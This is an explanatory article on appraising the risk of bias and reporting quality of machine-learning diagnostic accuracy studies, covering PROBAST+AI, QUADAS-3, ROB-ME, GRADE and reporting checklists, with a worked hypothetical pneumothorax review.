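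Reviewers use the evaluation questions to check whether a team tested the model only on its training data and whether information leaked between the training and test sets. They also check whether the team artificially balanced the test data, for example by duplicating rare cases, which would distort PPV.

PROBAST+AI can't replace a check for missing confidence intervals. Moons and colleagues distinguish bias from imprecision, so a study can have a low risk of bias and still be too small to be useful. Reviewers may also rate a model as low risk without external validation if the team developed it on a large dataset, validated it internally and had no problems in the other areas. Reviewers should therefore report the type of validation separately from the risk-of-bias rating.

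Most reviewers of diagnostic accuracy studies have used QUADAS-2, published in 2011. Its four areas are patient selection, the index test (the test under study), the reference standard, and flow and timing (which patients received which tests, and when). The University of Bristol, which hosts the tool on its website, now recommends its successor, QUADAS-3, published in February 2026. *Quadas-3* (2026) lists the main changes, including a new analysis area that replaces flow and timing.

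For machine learning, the most useful change is that reviewers judge each accuracy estimate instead of each study. A paper may contain a cross-validated result with leakage and a sound result from another hospital, and a single rating can't describe both. Reviewers also define an ideal accuracy study for their question and compare the real studies with it. For a model that will read emergency X-rays, the ideal study might include every emergency patient with suspected disease, so reviewers can easily see the problem with a study that used healthy volunteers.

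*Piloting QUADAS-3* (2025) describes trials of the tool on five research papers and with 16 people at a conference, seven researchers who thought aloud while using it, and seven who used it in real reviews. Most liked it, but a pilot this small can't show whether different reviewers will give the same ratings.

In *Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI*, Guni, Sounderajah and colleagues (2024) planned to finish QUADAS-AI, the QUADAS version for AI studies, by the end of 2024, but no completed tool appears to be available as of early December 2026. Until one is, reviewers can use QUADAS-3 and add the PROBAST+AI questions on leakage and artificially balanced data.

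Reviewers use ROB-ME to judge whether missing studies or results have biased a meta-analysis. They choose which meta-analyses to assess, record which eligible studies lack results, consider whether whole studies may be missing, and answer eight questions about each meta-analysis. The final rating is low risk, high risk or "some concerns". Page and colleagues designed the tool for the effects of treatments, so reviewers of diagnostic models have to adapt it, for example by asking whether a result is missing because of disappointing accuracy rather than a lack of statistical significance.

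| Tool | What reviewers judge | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PROBAST+AI | Each prediction model's development and evaluation | Current; replaced the 2019 version in March 2025 |
| QUADAS-2 | Each diagnostic accuracy study | Superseded, but common in published reviews |
| QUADAS-3 | Each diagnostic accuracy estimate | Current since February 2026 |
| QUADAS-AI | Diagnostic accuracy studies of AI | In development |
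| ROB-ME | Each meta-analysis, for missing evidence | Available, but designed for treatment effects |

Neither ROB-ME nor PROBAST+AI covers the common problem of a team testing, say, ten models and publishing only the best. ROB-ME excludes it because the study does supply a result. Page and colleagues refer users to two other tools for this kind of selection, but both are for studies of treatments. PROBAST+AI has no question on selective reporting, but Moons and colleagues allow reviewers to assess additional points. An obvious one is whether the paper states how many models the team tried and how it chose the one it reported.

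### How reviewers use the tools

Many reviewers have skipped quality appraisal or done it incompletely. *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) examined reviews published up to December 2020. Its abstract gives the total as 50, but the main text and percentages use 48. Reviewers assessed quality in some form in 36 of these reviews and used QUADAS-2 in 27. Others used tools designed for different kinds of study, such as the Jadad score for randomised trials.

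The reviews that used QUADAS-2 covered 423 primary studies.

| Area | Studies at high or unclear risk of bias |
|---|---|
| Patient selection | 57% |
| Flow and timing | 37% |
| Reference standard | 29% |
| Index test | 26% |

Patient selection was the weakest area, which fits the large effect that case mix can have on AUC. But "high or unclear" combines two different findings. Of 115 studies of CT, MRI and similar scans, 47% were at unclear risk for patient selection and only 14% at high risk. So for most of the studies rated high or unclear, the reviewers couldn't tell how the team had chosen its patients.

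Ratings also depend on who makes them. Langenhuijsen, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias*, studied 139 reviews that used the 2019 version of PROBAST. They measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.04 to 0.26 across PROBAST's four areas.

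Kappa can be low when nearly every study gets the same rating, even if reviewers usually agree, so these values may be less alarming than they look. If two reviewers each rate 95 of 100 studies as high risk and agree on 90, they would be expected to agree on about 90.5 by chance. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05. Langenhuijsen and colleagues accept that such a ceiling effect may also have hidden changes in quality over time. They suggest training raters or changing the tool.

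An easier step is to agree on how to interpret the questions before rating any studies. In *Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein*, an early review to use QUADAS-3, two reviewers discussed the questions first and then rated the studies independently. They rated an estimate as high risk overall if any area was high, and as low only if every area was low. Publishing such a rule lets readers see how reviewers combined separate judgements into one rating.

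Language models can provide a further check. *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* (2025) tested four models from early 2025 or before on ten papers. On average, they gave the right answer for the right reason 73% of the time. The models sometimes described cut-offs as fixed in advance when the researchers had chosen them from the data. This error matters a great deal in this field because choosing cut-offs from the data can inflate sensitivity. Current models may do much better, but reviewers should still check each answer against the paper.

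### From four reports to one summary

A hypothetical review of models that detect pneumothorax on chest X-rays shows how reviewers can combine these steps. Its protocol specifies emergency patients, one X-ray per patient, an expert panel as the reference standard, and sensitivity and specificity as the main metrics. The search finds four studies.

| Study | Patients with and without pneumothorax | The paper reports | Recovered by the reviewers | Still missing |
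|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 and 150, emergency | Sensitivity 0.84, specificity 0.92 | All four counts; CIs of 0.71–0.92 and 0.87–0.95 | Results at other cut-offs |
| B | 80 and 320, emergency | Sensitivity 0.85, accuracy 0.88 | 68 true positives; specificity of 0.88–0.89; CIs of 0.76–0.91 and 0.84–0.92 | Exact number of false positives (34 to 38) |
| C | 100 and 100, healthy volunteers as controls | AUC 0.97 | Approximate CI of 0.93–0.99 | Sensitivity and specificity |
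| D | 40 and 160, emergency | Sensitivity 0.91, specificity 0.95 | Nothing, because 0.91 is impossible with 40 patients | A reliable result |

Study A has the same counts as the earlier example of 200 patients. For Study B, the reviewers calculated that 68 of the 80 patients with pneumothorax were true positives. An accuracy of 0.88 means that the model was right about 350 to 354 of the 400 people, so it correctly classified 282 to 286 of the 320 without pneumothorax. The interval for specificity covers all of these possibilities.

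In Study D, 36 correct answers would give a sensitivity of 0.90 and 37 would give 0.925. The reviewers ask the authors for the counts but get no reply. They leave the study out of the main summary, list it as unusable, and check whether leaving it out changes the result. Studies A and B together found 110 of 130 ill patients, or 85%. Adding Study D would raise this to 86% with either count, so leaving it out makes little difference to sensitivity.

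In the registry, the reviewers also find two completed studies with no published results, which planned to include a total of 100 ill patients. If their models had found only 70 of these patients, the combined sensitivity would fall from 85% to 180 of 230, or 78%. The reviewers don't know the real figure, but the missing studies could matter far more than Study D.

A careless summary might say that "performance ranged from 0.84 to 0.97", which mixes sensitivity with AUC and emergency patients with healthy volunteers. A more accurate one would be:

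- **Emergency patients (Studies A and B):** The models found 84% and 85% of people with pneumothorax, with confidence intervals of 71% to 92% and 76% to 91%. They cleared 92% and about 89% of people without it.
- **Healthy volunteers as controls (Study C):** The model had an AUC of 0.97, which doesn't show how well it would work in an emergency department.
- **Unavailable results:** One published study had an impossible sensitivity, and two completed studies had no published results.

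The reviewers can't say which model is best, because no two models were tested on the same patients. They also shouldn't give a prediction interval, because two studies are too few to estimate how much performance varies between models.

### Grading certainty

Reviewers usually grade the certainty of a finding with GRADE, a system with four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Accuracy results from well-designed studies start at high. Reviewers can lower the grade for risk of bias, for patients or tests that don't match the question, for unexplained differences between studies, for imprecision and for suspected publication bias.

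Suppose the reviewers in the invented review judge Studies A and B to be at low risk of bias. The finding on sensitivity starts at high certainty. They lower it to moderate because one confidence interval extends down to 71%, and then to low because two completed studies are missing and could change the answer. By lowering the grade, the reviewers warn readers that the true sensitivity may be substantially different from the estimate of 85%, though they don't correct the estimate itself.

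Page and colleagues advise completing ROB-ME before using GRADE, although when they published the tool they were still working out how its ratings should affect the grade. Reviewers can reasonably lower certainty by one level when the ROB-ME rating is high risk. A non-significant funnel-plot test is not a good reason to reverse this, since such tests often miss real selection. Brini and Leung also want reviewers to acknowledge the risk of publication bias even when the tests are negative.

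It makes more sense to lower the grade for specific signs of publication bias, such as registered studies without results or a search limited to journals, than to lower it in every review of medical machine learning because publication in the field is selective. If every finding lost a level, readers couldn't use the grade to distinguish a review with two known missing studies from one that had traced every registered study. Reviewers can mention the general risk in the text.

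Some reviewers do not grade the certainty of their evidence. *Meta-Analysis of AI Integration in Abdominal Imaging for Liver Fibrosis and MASLD* did not use GRADE because it is difficult to apply to diagnostic accuracy. Without a grade, however, readers may treat a precise-looking average as established. Reviewers who do not grade certainty can still list the main reasons for doubt beside each estimate.

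### What peer reviewers can ask for

Much of this reconstruction would be unnecessary if papers reported a few more numbers. Peer reviewers can ask for them before publication, when authors still have the data to hand and a strong reason to answer.

Three reporting guidelines support such requests. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers prediction models, including their confidence intervals. STARD-AI covers diagnostic accuracy studies of AI. It extends STARD, an older guideline whose items include confidence intervals for accuracy and a table of test results against the reference standard. CLAIM covers AI in medical imaging. Its items include measures of uncertainty, accuracy estimates with their precision, the planned sample size, and where to find the protocol.

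Reviewers need an appraisal tool to judge a study, because a paper can follow every item in a reporting guideline and still describe a badly biased study. Complete reporting at least lets reviewers see the bias.

For a model that gives a yes-or-no answer, a peer reviewer could ask for:

- the full two-by-two table for each test set, with the cut-off and how the team chose it
- the number of patients as well as the number of images
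- a confidence interval for each main result, and the method used to calculate it
- the number of models the team tried and the reason for choosing the one it reported
- a file with the model's score and the correct answer for every test case.

A file of patient-level results would be the most useful to reviewers. For a test set of 200 patients, it needs only 200 rows, each with an anonymous patient code, the reference-standard result and the model's score. Reviewers could then calculate almost any metric, choose cut-offs that give every study the same specificity, and run a bootstrap that accounts for several images per patient. If two models share a test set, a second column of scores would let reviewers compare them directly.

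Sharing these scores is less of a privacy concern than sharing scans or full records, though hospitals may still need to approve it. If they refuse, the team can publish two-by-two tables at several cut-offs. Peer reviewers can also run the consistency software on the submitted numbers, so authors can correct a mistyped result before it enters a meta-analysis.

### Whether checklists change practice

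The 2025 review of CLAIM adherence combined earlier assessments of medical-imaging papers. Across 18 reviews covering 993 studies, papers reported an average of 63% of the applicable items. Among 421 individual studies, the median was 68%.

The papers often omit many of the numbers that reviewers need. Eleven items were missing from at least half of the papers, including confidence intervals or other measures of uncertainty, accuracy estimates with their precision, the reason for the sample size, the registration number and the location of the protocol. Some of the assessments may also be unreliable. In one part of the analysis, several people had rated the papers in 28 of the 33 reviews, but only three of those 28 reviews reported how well the raters agreed.

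Papers published after the CLAIM checklist appeared in 2020 reported a larger share of the applicable items than earlier papers, but the total number of reported items did not differ significantly. The checklist may have helped, but the comparison had no control group, and standards may have been improving anyway. Neither measure rose significantly after 2020, so any improvement seems to have stalled.

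Evidence on other guidelines is also mixed. In *Consolidated Reporting Guidelines for Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Modeling Studies*, Klement and El Emam (2023) cite several studies in which guideline use was associated with more complete reporting, and an inconclusive evaluation of guidelines in peer review. The association doesn't show that guidelines improved reporting, because better-organised teams may be more likely both to use them and to report fully.

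The number of guidelines may be part of the problem. Klement and El Emam combined 17 high-quality sources of guidance on machine-learning studies into a list of 37 items, and none of the 17 covered them all. They warn that authors and editors may struggle to choose between overlapping checklists. A newer scoring system, *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, was published online in December 2025 and should make it easier to compare how thoroughly researchers in different fields report their models.

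A journal could get stronger evidence on whether a short, specific request works better than a full checklist. It could randomly assign some submissions to a peer reviewer who asks only for the two-by-two table, the confidence intervals and the file of predictions, and then compare the published papers.
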